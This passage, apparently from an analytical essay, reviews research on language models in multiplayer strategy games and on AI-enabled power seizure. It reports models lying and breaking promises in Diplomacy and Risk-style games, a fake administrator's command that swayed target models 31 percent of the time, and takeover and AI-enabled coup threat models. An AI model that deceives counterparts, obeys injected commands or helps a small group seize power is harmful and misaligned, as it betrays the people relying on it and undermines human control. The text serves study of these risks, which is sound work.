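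Duffy and colleagues also tested whether a player could break up an alliance against it. In their setup, all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but lies still succeeded only 11 percent of the time. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey worked 31 percent of the time. Any improvement in a power's rating of Turkey counted as success, and Turkey was a weak power with four centres. All six targets also ran on the same small model, so stronger opponents might have resisted better.

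Models often broke their promises, from 35 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 percent for Kimi-K2. Their average scores in the game were almost the same, so breaking promises did not clearly help or hurt in this setting.

Deception worked better in a newer game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified four-player version of the board game Risk in which each player secretly needs to conquer two particular regions. Players negotiate in private and can break any deal. The researchers gave a group of models different instructions and had them play from 162 starting positions.

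| Instruction to the model | Games won |
|---|---|
| Don't negotiate | 12.3% |
| Deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| No special instruction | 22.2% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Get more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Deception helped, but hardly more than tough bargaining did. A player restricted to one partner seems to have done worse than one who could switch, though the difference could be chance. Each game started afresh, as in the Diplomacy experiments with language models, so players never met the same liar again in a later game. Zijlstra's account of Cicero's excuses suggests that deception would help less if they did.

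The rules also made balancing difficult. Players saw only their own and neighbouring territories and didn't know each other's objectives, so they often couldn't tell who was about to win. In one game, Yellow made alliances with Blue and Green, persuaded Blue to attack Green, pretended to forgive Blue for a betrayal, and then betrayed Blue to win.

O'Neill and colleagues also recruited 40 people, who played 82 games against three models at a time without knowing which models they were. People won 41.5 percent of these games. From the same starting positions, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent, which is not a meaningful difference. Both won far more than the 25 percent expected if all four players were equal, so their opponents evidently didn't unite well enough to hold them to that level. O'Neill and colleagues didn't report how often the other players attacked the leader.

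Players who attack at the same time have not necessarily formed a coalition. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), having more than two players raised the chance of war by 16 percentage points, and 78.5 percent of the wars in these larger games had more than one attacker. Often all three players attacked in the same period, which is closer to a general breakdown of trust than to two rivals uniting against a third. Communication made war less likely. When the game had a known length of exactly ten periods, it always ended in war, presumably because players have little reason to trust a promise when there is no later period in which to punish whoever breaks it.

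Language models can at least argue for a counter-coalition. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), AI agents had to elect a leader. By the ninth round, one agent saw a rival bloc gathering votes and asked an independent candidate to "stop splintering the vote and rally behind Agent 2". Many opposition politicians in Hungary and Kenya have made the same appeal. This is only one message, however, and making such an appeal is easier than getting anyone to accept it.

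### Forecasting what rivals will do

Cicero's planner predicts each rival's next move, and a coalition builder in real politics has to make similar predictions. AI has become about as good as the best people at forecasting public events in general. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. Metaculus also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

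Forecasting contests cover more than politics, and their questions are about events that the forecasts don't affect. A coalition builder needs to know something more specific, such as whether a party leader would accept two ministries, and making the offer may change the answer. Good results in a forecasting contest therefore don't prove that an AI could have predicted Nitish Kumar's change of sides in India, let alone brought it about. Forecasts also give a leader no advantage over rivals who can buy the same ones.

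### Could an AI, or someone with its help, outrun every coalition?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six capabilities that could help an AI gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The others are strategy, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence.

Bostrom also discusses why human conspirators hold back. If 60 people out of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40, 35 of the 60 could then exclude the remaining 25. Bostrom argues that this problem of self-enforcing coalitions wouldn't restrain an AI that acts as a single agent, because it has no internal factions to fear. But such an AI would still need human partners at first, and they would have as much reason to worry about being excluded next as the weak players in Wuhan did.

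In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could get such an advantage even if AI improved gradually, by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. He accepted that the second to tenth strongest projects could combine to beat the first, but noted that the second to tenth strongest states could do the same to the strongest state and usually don't. He expected two or three blocs of similar strength instead. He also thought a broad coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader, because one of its many members would leak or sell them.

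The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the rivals wouldn't need to form an alliance, because the world economy would have the same effect. Companies that sell technology to each other earn money to develop more. A company that hoards its technology earns less, can afford less computing power and falls behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors, a rich parent company or a government with the power to tax could fund such a company for years.

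Kokotajlo also doubted that a company could take over the world just by selling very good products, because its success would attract attention and somebody would tax, copy or nationalise it. This is compatible with his view that rivals seldom unite, since a government can tax or nationalise a company within its borders without forming an alliance. The argument is weaker if the leader is a government or has a government's support.

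Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a small group could use AI to take over a state. The group might have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at planning strategy, persuading people and finding legal weaknesses. It might also need fewer supporters. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to the ruler replaced the soldiers and officials, the ruler would no longer need human cooperation, and strikes or civil disobedience might have little effect.

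Most theories of coalitions assume that nobody can win alone, and this argument removes that assumption. It also implies that the group's human allies would be in danger, because Forethought expects that a successful ruler could replace even them. Allies who foresaw this would have good reason to refuse to help at the start, while the ruler still needed them. The argument is about what could happen if AI were far more capable than it was when Forethought wrote, and if armies and governments had already put it to work. No experiment has tested it.

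### Who gets the advice, and who notices

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the leader's rivals have advice of similar quality. For this reason, Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI with several independent groups, and regards a single dominant AI project as much more dangerous than several comparable ones. But access to AI may not be enough. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), people played Diplomacy against Cicero while receiving advice from Cicero itself. On each turn, each player randomly received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

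Beginners who received both kinds of advice did about as well as experienced players, but Cicero still won eight of the 12 games. The experienced players accepted 6 percent of the suggested moves and the beginners 33 percent. Both groups accepted even fewer of the suggested messages, although many of the messages they wrote differed only slightly from Cicero's suggestions. Real politicians might listen more to an adviser they had chosen and tested themselves, but the experiment still suggests that a leader who follows good advice can stay ahead of rivals who get the same advice and follow only part of it.

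Rivals can count a leader's seats or supply centres but can't see what an AI adviser recommended, which makes it even harder to tell whether a run of wins came from skill or luck. Players in Wongkamjan's study became more suspicious once they knew an AI was present, but they didn't always suspect the right player. A leader who uses an AI privately and sends every message in his or her own name would give them fewer clues. Secrecy protects such a leader only while the wins look ordinary, because Diplomacy players can react to a growing army without knowing why it is growing.

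It is harder to say whether good advice does more to unite rivals or divide them. The answer depends partly on how many defections a counter-coalition can survive. Suppose each rival independently either stays firm or gives in to the leader's offers. Advice helps the leader find the most tempting offer for each rival, which lowers the chance that the rival stays firm. It also helps the rivals find better terms for one another, which raises that chance.

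| Chance that each rival stays firm | Coalition succeeds if it needs all three rivals | Coalition succeeds if it needs any three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 68% |
| 80% | 51% | 94% |
| 90% | 73% | 99% |

If the leader's advice lowers each rival's firmness from 80 to 60 percent, a coalition that needs everybody loses more than half of its chance of success. A coalition with two members to spare still succeeds two times out of three. Advice on dividing opponents is therefore most dangerous when the leader is already strong enough that everyone else has to take part. (In reality, rivals' decisions are not independent. One defection may cause others, which would make the leader's position better than these figures suggest.)

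AI advisers could help rivals with some of the problems that have delayed counter-coalitions. They might detect a pattern of wins sooner, estimate which partners are likely to keep their word, or suggest a division of the gains that no partner would want to renegotiate. It is less certain whether current models would recommend balancing without being asked. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with people in simulated international crises and found that the models' stated reasons included deterrence and managing risk, but rarely the need to balance an opponent's power. Those reasons may not show how the models would act, and a user could ask about balancing directly.

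Rivals who rely on AI also give the leader something new to attack. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, the fake administrator's command worked on nearly a third of attempts. A leader who could do this to rivals' advisers would not have to outbid or outargue anyone. The targets were small models from 2025 with no instructions to resist, so the rate for a well-protected adviser should be lower. But if all the rivals use the same adviser, a single weakness could affect them all.
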